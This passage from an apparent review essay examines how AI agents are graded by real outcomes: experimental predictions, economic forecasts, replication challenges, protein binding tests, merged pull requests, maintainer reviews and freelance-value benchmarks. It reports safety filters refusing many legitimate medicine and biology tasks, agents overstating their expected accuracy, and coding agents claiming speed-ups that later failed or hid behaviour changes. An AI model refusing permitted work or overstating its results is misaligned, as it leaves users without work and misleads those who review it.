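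The configurations also made the same mistakes. On the public tasks, rankings from different configurations had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other, but only 0.33 with the measurements. One shared mistake was to rank results as if they rose or fell steadily with temperature, concentration or composition. In groups where such a condition varied, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed it almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. In a task on copper-gold electrodes, seven configurations submitted the same order by composition and four submitted the exact reverse, although composition was almost unrelated to the result.

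This habit probably does less harm in practice than the benchmark suggests. The specialists who built the benchmark avoided series in which the result rises or falls strictly with one condition, because an agent could rank those by extending the trend. Such series are common in ordinary laboratory work, where the assumption would often be right.

The agents also judged their own accuracy poorly. In 63 reports, the agent stated the correlation it expected. These expectations were 0.20 too high on average and had almost no relationship with the actual scores. SciPredict found the same weakness in models from 2025, and it was still present in these much newer agents, which could do their own research.

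### Results on the unpublished tasks

The 16 unpublished tasks come from four series of experiments, on small antibodies against the coronavirus, variants of a cancer antibody, reaction conditions and battery electrolytes. Twelve of the thirteen configurations ranked them significantly better than random. The exception, Claude Fable 5.1, had only two scored tasks. These tasks provide the study's clearest evidence that the agents can predict experiments, because the agents could not have read the results or found them.

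It is much less clear how well they can do so in general. All thirteen configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked ten electrolytes by how well they conduct ions. For a second property of electrolytes from the same series, the range of voltages they tolerate, the scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07. When so many systems all do that badly, either they share a false belief or the measurement captured something other than its description suggests.

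On the public tasks, the four leading configurations that completed nearly everything averaged 0.41, against 0.27 for the trailing seven. On the unpublished tasks, their averages were much closer, at 0.35 and 0.32. One possible reason is that the stronger models remembered more of the published results. But the scores on the 16 unpublished tasks are very uncertain, and the configurations did not all complete the same ones. For example, a safety filter stopped GPT-6 Astra on four antibody-binding tasks, three of which were among the easier ones for the other systems. No two configurations differ significantly on the unpublished tasks, so the results don't show which model predicts best.

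### How task selection and refusals affect the ranking

Tu and colleagues chose the public tasks partly by difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's pilot scores. They included one task from each of 29 subfields and picked the other 71 for scientific quality, the computation they required and "informative difficulty". Selecting for informative difficulty could mean dropping tasks that Astra did well on, tasks it failed, or both.

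As a rough estimate, suppose the selection removed tasks on which Astra did well, lowering its average pilot score on the remaining tasks by 0.10. Its official mean would fall by only about 0.066, because about two thirds of the variation in its scores across repeated runs came from the task and the rest was luck. A rival's mean would fall by about 0.026, because the typical correlation between two configurations' scores on the same tasks was only 0.26. The selection would therefore lower Astra's score relative to the rival's by about 0.04. If it had removed Astra's failures instead, Astra would gain a similar advantage.

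A shift of 0.04 could change the order within the leading group, whose means all lie within 0.09, but it is too small to explain the significant differences between the groups, which are at least 0.14. Dropping easy tasks would also lower all scores, so 0.478 does not show how well Opus 5.5 would rank a typical set of experiments from these journals. Model scores were not used to choose the unpublished tasks.

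Refusals have a larger effect. Anthropic's filter for biological risks led Opus 5.5 to refuse 56 of the public tasks and Fable 5.1 to refuse 69, including every medicine task. These two models come last if a refusal scores −1, but Opus 5.5 comes first if refusals are excluded. If a refusal scored 0, the average for a random ranking, Opus 5.5 would average about 0.22, level with the weakest configuration that completed nearly all the tasks.

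Whether to count refusals depends on the purpose of the comparison. A medical researcher who needs a prediction gets nothing from a model that refuses, while someone comparing scientific judgment would want to leave refusals out. The other configurations scored about as well on the tasks Opus 5.5 refused as on the rest, so it does not seem to have avoided difficult ones, but that doesn't show how it would have done on them. It averaged 0.606 on the 14 chemistry tasks it completed and 0.185 on the four biology tasks. Opus 5.5 also came first on the 28 tasks that all thirteen configurations completed, but 20 of those were in materials science.

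### Forecasting effects in social science

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict treatment effects in survey experiments, such as how far a message moves people's opinions. They had the model answer as many different Americans, with and without the treatment, and took the difference in its answers as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects from 70 experiments, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, as good as or better than those of human forecasters.

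Ashokkumar and colleagues published the final version in *Nature* in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments came out after GPT-4's training cutoff, but the archive also includes results that could have been in its training data. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, found that GPT-4's predictions for a single large experiment had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

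A high correlation shows that a model can tell large effects from small ones, but not that it gets their size right. If a model doubled every effect, the correlation would still be perfect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, therefore measured the size of the errors. The procedure was as follows:

1. Vivalt collected the plans that economists had registered before their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials, and found 39 papers whose results first became public in 2026.
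2. Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into 14,103 forecasting questions without seeing the papers, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them.
3. Vivalt matched the questions to numbers in the papers and converted the effects to standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. This left 3,068 effects to forecast. A stricter check that each question and result matched left 1,459, from 36 papers.
4. Six models forecast the effects from the plans alone, without web search. Each model's score covers only papers released after its cutoff.

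GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD, or about five points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 100. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. A few papers account for much of the error, but Astra's mean squared error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any single paper is left out.

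For each effect, the models also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result 75 to 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. These models seem to have identified which results were hard to predict, unlike the models in SciPredict. This may be partly because a registered plan often includes the planned number of participants. A forecaster can expect a small sample to give an erratic result without knowing anything about the treatment.

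### Measurement error and missing results

An experiment gives only an estimate of the true value, so even a perfect forecaster will miss the reported one. The reliability of a measurement, *R*, is the share of the variation in measured values that reflects real differences rather than error. If the errors are random, the correlation between perfect predictions and the measurements is

√*R*

If an experiment's results have a reliability *R* of 0.8, the highest correlation a forecaster can expect with them is 0.89, and if *R* is 0.5, it is 0.71. Two separate measurements of the same things have a correlation of only *R*, because both contain errors. A perfect forecaster would therefore agree with a noisy experiment better than a repeat of the experiment would.

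In the Science Prediction Universe, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. Most of this gap must come from mistakes that the agents share, because measurement error is unlikely to be large enough to explain it. If the agents were equally good and made independent mistakes, a correlation of 0.52 between their rankings would mean that each had a correlation of √0.52, or 0.72, with the true order. Measurement error could reduce that to 0.33 only if the measurements had a reliability of about 0.2, which means that four fifths of their variation would be error. That is implausible for experiments that specialists picked for their clear differences.

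Tu and colleagues do not estimate the reliability of the published measurements, so the highest achievable score is unclear. They calculate a maximum only for tasks with tied values, where it is at least 0.956. The true maximum is lower wherever neighbouring candidates differ by less than the measurement error.

When the score is a squared error, evaluators can subtract the part that comes from random error. A forecast *f* of a true effect *τ*, graded against an estimate with standard error SE, has an expected squared error of

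(*f* − *τ*)² + SE²

The second term is the same for every forecaster, like the chance term in the Brier score. For the 538 questions from Astra's period with known standard errors, Vivalt's subtraction reduced Astra's mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so nearly 40% of its apparent error was sampling error in the trials. The subtraction also makes Astra's lead look larger. Astra's error was 57% of the error from predicting the average effect in the other papers before the subtraction, and 45% after it.

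This correction accounts only for chance differences in who takes part in a study. A faulty instrument or a badly run treatment can shift a result without increasing its standard error.

Selective publication makes the published results a biased sample. Suppose researchers test 50 treatments that work and 50 that don't, and publish all the successes but only one in five of the failures. Sixty results appear, and 50 of them are positive. A model that always predicts success would be right on 83% of the published results but only half of all the results. A model could learn to do this from the literature, which has the same bias.

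Writing questions from registered plans helps because the plans list outcomes before anyone knows which ones will look good. But Vivalt could grade only the outcomes that papers later reported. About 10% of the 14,103 original questions reached the main analysis. Many of the others were probably unsuitable for harmless reasons, such as asking about a subgroup that nobody analysed. If economists were also less likely to report disappointing outcomes, the grading would favour optimistic models and understate how well the benchmark of always predicting no effect performs. Vivalt also warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

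### Predicting which findings will replicate

Another way to avoid relying on the published result is to repeat the study and use the new result as the label. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams built automated systems to estimate the probability that a published claim would hold up in new data. They received the claim, details of the article and key statistics before the outcomes of the repeated studies were public. The challenge used the Brier score, which is 0.25 if the answer is always 50%.

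| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate among the top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate among the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, the systems' probabilities contained almost no information. The organisers then released the outcomes for the teams to train on. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. The number of teams that beat 0.25 may slightly overstate how well the teams did, because it counts each team's best entry, chosen after the results were known, and teams could submit up to three entries in the first round.

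In the third round, the systems could still separate strong claims from weak ones, but their probabilities were less well calibrated. Claims they rated very likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests three reasons. The teams may have expected the higher replication rate of earlier rounds, the new claims came from health behaviour research rather than the earlier mix of social and behavioural science, and the round included only 41 claims.

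The lower replication rate explains only a small part of the decline. A forecaster who gave every claim the average rate from the first two rounds, 53.5%, would have scored about 0.254 in the third, just worse than the baseline. That difference could make a borderline team score worse than the baseline, but it doesn't explain the much worse scores that several teams received. The fall in the rate could also be chance, because a rate based on 41 claims has a standard error of about eight percentage points. The change of subject could have worsened scores more if the systems had learned warning signs that apply only to the earlier fields, but one small round is too little evidence to tell whether they had.

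After the second round, the Center for Open Science set a target of Brier scores consistently below 0.20, which automated predictions would have to meet before they could help relieve the strain on peer review. Even a forecaster who knew which effects were real could not expect to score zero. If a repeated study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the best forecast for a true claim is 0.8, which has an expected Brier score of 0.16.

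### Testing what a model proposes

A laboratory can also test something the model has invented. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory tests of proteins that the company's models had designed to attach to particular targets. Nobody had made these proteins before, so the models could not look up whether they worked.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a rate of 19%, but the two rates are comparable only if the targets and tests were equally demanding.

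OpenAI could have raised or lowered the overall success rate considerably by choosing different targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report, gives the number of successes for each of the five targets: 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, the success rate ranged from about 28% to under 2%.

In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Of the new sequences, 128 of 182 small antibodies (70%) and 179 of 272 fragments of antibody drugs (66%) bound to their target. These rates are much higher because the task is easier. The original antibodies already bind, so the model only has to preserve the binding.

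A success rate measures the whole process, including the specialised models that filtered the candidates. It doesn't show how many good designs the filter rejected, or whether GPT-6.2 could tell its good designs from its bad ones. OpenAI could test this by asking the model for each design's probability of binding before the experiment, and by sending some rejected designs to the laboratory too. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug. oaoage notes that the proteins have yet to be tested for stability, safety, biological activity and whether they bind only to the intended target.

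## Merged code as a grade

The people who run a software project grade code when they decide whether to merge it. Unlike a laboratory test of a designed protein, they may grade the same submission differently depending on who sent it. Their decision often comes within a day, much sooner than most forecasting questions resolve, and open-source projects publish it, so researchers have collected tens of thousands of these decisions.

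### From proposed change to label

Most open-source projects use the website GitHub, where a coding agent's work becomes a label in four steps:

1. A person gives the agent a task, such as fixing a reported bug. The agent edits the code, and the agent or its user opens a pull request with a description of the change.
2. The project's automated checks build the software and run its tests.
3. Maintainers may read the change, comment on it, ask for revisions or make revisions themselves.
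4. Someone with permission merges the request or closes it without merging. Otherwise it stays open.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that the agent Devin submitted to the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin reported that a function that finds free time slots had taken about 6 seconds on a large calendar and now took 70 milliseconds. Devin added a test with a two-second limit. Three minutes later a maintainer suggested a limit of one second, a colleague approved the change, and the first maintainer merged it 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it. Nobody reported measuring the speed again. The merge shows that two maintainers wanted the change, but the size of the speed-up rests on Devin's own figures.

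Pull requests that are still open have no label yet, and leaving them out can bias the result because rejections take longer than merges. Qi and colleagues studied 1,105 closed requests in which agents tried to make software faster. The median merge took 1.2 hours and the median rejection 24.3 hours. About 74% of the decisions made within an hour were merges, compared with 57% of all decisions. An early count therefore overstates an agent's success, much as early "yes" answers can distort a forecaster's score.

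### The AIDev figures

The main data source is AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. Its most widely studied part covers 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, with data up to 1 August 2025. The table combines merge rates from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) with decision times from *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026), which gives them for three of the agents.

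| Agent | Requests | Merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | under 1 hour |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | – |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | – |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 13 hours |
| All | 33,596 | 71.5% | – |

Another 21.6% of the requests had closed without merging, and 6.9% were still open. The overall merge rate of 71.5% mostly reflects Codex, which wrote two thirds of the requests. The other four agents together had a rate of 51%. Some decisions took far longer than the medians, which raised the average for Codex to 19.4 hours.

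### Why the rates do not rank the agents

An agent that gets easier work should have a higher merge rate. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of changes to documentation but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. However, the mix of tasks explains almost none of the gap between Codex and Copilot. If Copilot had received Codex's mix of tasks but kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still have been about 43%. But the task labels are broad, and a "fix" can be a corrected typo or a week's work.

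The agents also differ in who decides whether to merge their code. Qi and colleagues found that a bot account opens the pull requests of Copilot and Devin, so somebody else has to merge them. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the request comes from the account of the person using the agent, who often has permission to merge it. In their sample of performance fixes, users had merged their own agent's work in 81% of the merged Codex requests, 95% of the Cursor ones and 84% of the Claude Code ones. They usually did so within an hour and nearly always without commenting.

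A user can also review the agent's work and submit only what seems good. This keeps some failures out of the data and raises the merge rate without making the agent any better. Suppose that half of an agent's changes are worth merging. If a bot account submits them all, the merge rate is 50%. If the user first discards four out of five bad changes, 50 good ones and 10 bad ones remain out of every 100, and the merge rate rises to 83%. Nachuma and Zibran note that AIDev does not distinguish pull requests that an agent made autonomously from those that a person asked for, so nobody can correct for this screening.

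In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of the AIDev pull requests, and none on 98.2% of those from Codex. People may have read the code without commenting, but we can't tell from the data how carefully.

Some projects accept agents' code more readily than others. Qi and colleagues calculated what share of earlier agent requests each project had merged before a new performance fix arrived. Projects accepted 33% of the new fixes when that share was at most 40%, and 84% when it was above 90%. The share predicted acceptance much better than the type of inefficiency, the tests or any attached measurements did.

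The code itself still seems to matter. Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, each pair by the same agent in the same project. Without seeing the outcomes, the model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs. It tended to choose fixes that replaced existing code over fixes that added new mechanisms. The result may overstate how much the original code mattered, because some merged fixes could have improved during review and the model could have memorized some outcomes from training.

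### Comparisons within the same projects

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used a statistical model to separate the agent's effect on merge rates from the project's. The table shows merge rates before and after this adjustment for 9,227 closed requests in 309 popular Python projects.

| Agent | Account that opens the request | Merge rate | Adjusted merge rate |
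|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | user | 79% | 84% |
| OpenAI Codex | user | 91% | 74% |
| Cursor | user | 55% | 64% |
| GitHub Copilot | bot | 70% | 60% |
| Devin | bot | 38% | 43% |

The adjustment moves Codex from first place to second, probably because many of its requests went to projects that merge almost everything. The difference between Codex and Claude Code could be due to chance (p = 0.18), as could the difference between Cursor and Copilot (p = 0.95). Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Code performs better, since it also worked in larger and more complex projects. But the three agents whose requests come from users' accounts still have the highest adjusted rates, and adjusting for the project does not remove the effects of screening and self-merging.

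Self-merging can have a large effect on comparisons between agents and people. Qi and colleagues looked at five projects in the first half of 2025, with 1,059 agent requests, almost all from Devin, and 953 human ones. The projects merged 41% of the agent requests and 80% of the human ones. Requests approved by a second person were merged at almost the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people. Without that approval, the rates were 12% and 61%, mostly because human authors merged their own work. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people.

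Self-merging is only part of the explanation, because reviewers also approved fewer agent requests (35% against 53%). At crewAI, one of the five projects, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in the instructions to a language model. The request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, a colleague approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it. A grade based on merging therefore counts Devin's request as a failure, even though the project later accepted the same change.

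Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* by holding the author constant too. They matched 567 Claude Code requests from early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had written without it for the same 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others. This seven-point gap is much smaller than the 39-point gap in the five projects, but developers still chose which work to give the agent. Claude Code's merge rate in AIDev was only 59.0%, so the rate depends heavily on whose requests researchers collect and whether they count open ones.

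### What a rejection means

Pull requests are sometimes rejected for reasons other than bad code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the comments, test results and revisions of 717 AIDev pull requests, 353 of them rejected. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of the rejections, for example because a test failed or a reviewer said the change did not work. In 31.2%, the cause was the workflow, such as another request having already made the same change. The other 33.1% had no visible reason. The agent was at fault in between 36% and 69% of the rejections, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were due to its failures.

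The reasons differ enough between agents to change a comparison. Combining Peralta and colleagues' sample with the rejection rates in the larger set from which they drew it gives these estimates:

| | OpenAI Codex | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of closed requests that projects rejected | 29% | 46% |
| Share of rejections with a clear agent failure | 48% | 24% |
| Share of closed requests with a clear agent failure | 14% | 11% |
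| The same, if all unexplained rejections were agent failures | 24% | 25% |

Devin's rejection rate is 17 points higher than Codex's, but the two agents have about the same rate of clear failures. Much of the difference in rejections comes from duplicates, inactivity and other workflow problems, which accounted for 45% of Devin's rejections and 17% of Codex's.

Ehsani and colleagues sorted 600 other rejected pull requests by the main reason for rejection. Of these, 38% had received no meaningful human review, 23% were duplicates, and 17% had failed the automated checks. Only 5% had code that a reviewer called incorrect or incomplete. One maintainer objected to a pull request's size, writing, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues examined, five were never meant to be merged and existed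 only to trigger a project's automated checks.

An unexplained rejection can still be deserved. Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce the claimed improvement in 30 rejected performance fixes and could run 23. The claim held up in six, held partly in four and failed in 13. Six of the fixes made the software slower, including one that made it take 80 times as long. The test was rough, because each version was run only three times and in 16 cases an AI agent had to devise the task used to measure speed. Still, the results suggest that treating every unexplained rejection as bad luck would overrate the agents.

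### What a merge means

An agent's code sometimes changes between submission and merging. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had visibly contributed to 15.4% of the 364 merged requests. In half of these cases the agent revised its code after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer changed the code directly. The share of merged requests with such contributions was 59% for Copilot and under 1% for Codex, so grading by merges gives Copilot more credit for other people's work.

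Watanabe and colleagues counted revisions more broadly and found them in 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests and about 41% of merged human ones. Revising code before merging it is a normal part of software development. It is a problem for grading only if researchers treat the final version as the agent's unaided work.

Performance fixes are a good test of what a merge proves, because anyone can compare the speed of the old and new versions. Maintainers seem to rarely ask for this comparison. In Qi and colleagues' sample, only 15% of the merged fixes came with a measurement, compared with 20% of the rejected ones.

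Qi and colleagues therefore measured 30 merged fixes themselves. They ran each version 12 times at three workload sizes and judged the result at the largest. A fix passed if it reduced the code's resource use by a statistically significant 5% or more and the result was consistent with any figure the agent had claimed.

| Result | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Improved performance, but by less than claimed | 3 |
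| No significant improvement, or slower | 9 |

Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed the software's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention. In one project, a limit on how often each client could make requests stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests that came with a fix would run on the old code, they passed there too, so they could not have shown that the fix had improved anything.

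A merge can be a particularly weak check when a project's owner merges a request they opened themselves. The owner of an audio project merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening the request. The fix was meant to save the data behind a sound's visual display so that zooming would not recalculate it. But the code never saved the decoded audio it was supposed to compare on the next zoom, so it recalculated everything each time.

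Qi and colleagues chose the 30 fixes from those that changed a test and that they could run without a network or database. This favoured small changes whose gains disappear easily, so the failure rate among all merged performance fixes could be lower. The 18 successes out of 30 cannot be compared with the six out of 23 among the rejected fixes, because the two groups went through different tests.

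Merged code can also be checked for bugs that appear later. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent requests with the same number of merged human ones, looking for changes later found to have introduced a defect. The agents' rates were similar or lower, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is some evidence that merged agent code was not unusually faulty. However, the samples were balanced by project period rather than by task, and the agents did a lot of documentation work, which is less likely to break anything. Data collection ended in November 2025, so bugs in the newest code had little time to appear.

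Researchers could also count how often a project later reverses a merged change. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reversals as a main outcome because projects also undo working code when they redesign something.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study that avoids many of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark grades an agent's solution by running automated tests. METR wanted to know how many of the solutions that pass would also satisfy the people who maintain the software. The study worked as follows:

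1. METR took solutions by five AI models to 95 of the problems, which came from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.
2. It recruited four active maintainers of these projects and had them review 296 AI-written changes on GitHub. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change.
3. For each change, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request revisions. If they wanted revisions, they said whether the change failed to solve the problem, broke other code or was poorly written.
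4. METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had really merged in the past.

Someone other than the submitter therefore reviewed every change, and all the models worked on the same problems. No user could screen the results first. METR counted solutions that had failed the automated tests as rejected. To check whether this was fair, the maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution for only one of those problems.

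The human-written changes show how much maintainers' decisions vary. All 47 had once been good enough to merge, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to a mergeable state on average, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which reviewers can disagree. A perfect agent could not expect to do much better than 68% under the same conditions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this reference:

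adjusted rate = share of AI-written changes accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. METR reports the gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates before and after this adjustment, and the approximate average rates in the table follow from those two gaps.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
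| After adjustment | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

All the human-written solutions pass the tests, so the test column does not change. METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% reference rate. With 47 changes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

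Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change, though they sometimes reject a good one. They accepted about 39% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, which becomes 58% after the adjustment. If they had also accepted one in ten bad changes, only about half of those AI-written changes would have been good enough. On the other hand, the maintainers may have recognised some human-written changes as code already in their project, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too wide.

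Unlike in ordinary review, maintainers also could not run the projects' automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI-written changes. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the difference may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

The gap is larger when METR converts the results into the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the automated tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR considers these estimates less stable because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

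METR does not conclude that the agents cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to the maintainers' objections, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Many of the objections concerned style or a project's conventions, problems an agent might fix if someone pointed them out. The study therefore measures the quality of first drafts, but a real merge can come after several revisions, as it did for many of the pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues studied.

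The study's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR says newer models might give different results. The trend within the study is a poor guide to what those results would be. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap for the agents of late 2026 could therefore be wider or narrower than 24 points.

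## Paid work and earned money as a grade

A maintainer who merges an AI system's code has accepted it, but usually pays nothing for it. Several evaluations therefore report results in dollars, which seem to show what the work is worth. Most of these amounts are what a client once paid a person for the same task. If an AI system completes a task that earned a freelancer $1,000, the evaluators credit it with $1,000, but nobody pays for the system's work.

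Past prices are useful as weights because they keep a small correction from counting as much as a month's work. But the client and freelancer agreed on the price before the AI system attempted the job, so it isn't evidence of whether anyone would buy the AI's version. It is also a poor guide to what the AI could earn, because a client who can get the same work from a model for $5 will not keep paying $1,000. Only a payment for the AI system's own work fully counts as a real-world outcome.

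### SWE-Lancer

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software work, in February 2025. Its 1,488 tasks came from jobs that Expensify had posted on the freelance website Upwork, and their original prices add up to $1 million. In 764 tasks, the model writes code and passes if the finished app works in automated tests that imitate a user. In the other 724, it takes the manager's role and passes if it chooses the same freelancer's proposal as the real manager did.

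The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "earned" about $403,000. On the half of the benchmark that OpenAI made public, it solved 26% of the coding tasks and 45% of the management tasks. The management tasks accounted for more than half of the money, so much of what a model could earn depended on agreeing with a manager's past decision. The answer key accepts only the proposal the manager chose, even if the manager thought another was equally good.

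OpenAI kept using the public coding tasks in its announcements, and in February 2026 it reported a score of 81% for GPT-5.3-Codex. A score that high makes it hard to tell newer models apart. Expensify's code is also public, so newer models may have been trained on the original fixes.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data visualizations. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced Upwork freelancers, who supplied most of the projects from their past work. The professionals reported prices totaling $143,991. They reported a median price of $200 per project and a median working time of 11.5 hours.

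The team also included 33 works it had found online. Their prices came from the creators, who stated the time taken and the value of their labor, rather than from a client.

The grading works as follows:

1. The AI agent receives the brief and the input files and produces a deliverable on its own.
2. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version. They have up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average in the first round.
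3. Each evaluator decides whether the AI's version satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work.
4. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

The best published rate has risen more than 16-fold in about a year.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
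| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest figure and also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. The July figure was initially 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects.

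Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals, but they can be estimated. A rate of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of 240 projects. If the projects are a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval is about 35% to 48%. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is therefore far too large to be luck, but Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is only one project.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also gave the agents more time, better tools and feedback. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the earliest agents had one hour per project and little useful software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when a task needed one. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital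 Labor Automation* also describes adding a second agent that criticises each deliverable, as a demanding client would, until the first agent has fixed it or the money runs out. The table doesn't show how Manus would have done with the same help.

### Dollars earned and dollars spent

Mazeika and colleagues also added up the past prices of the projects that each agent completed. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, $1,720, because the ones it completed were cheap. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, worth $858 and $1,280 respectively. With so few successes, the dollar total depends heavily on which projects an agent happens to complete. One project priced above $10,000 would have earned an agent more than five times Manus's total.

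A further measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which AI would have cut the cost of the whole set of projects:

1 − (total of the cheapest acceptable option for each project) / (total of the professionals' prices)

If no AI system completes a project, the professional is the cheapest acceptable option. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a client has to pay unless they know in advance which projects an AI system can do. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had cost that much, a success rate of 15.8% would have meant about $950 for each acceptable deliverable, before paying anyone to check them. The median professional charged $200. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and a client could spend less by giving the agent only suitable projects, but a high automation rate alone doesn't mean that using the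 agent saves money.

### A simulated client

The evaluators stand in for the client who paid for the original project, so every model can work on the same projects, which makes the comparison between models paired. The developers also don't have to find clients willing to risk a deadline on an untested agent, and the evaluators can grade the work as soon as it is finished.

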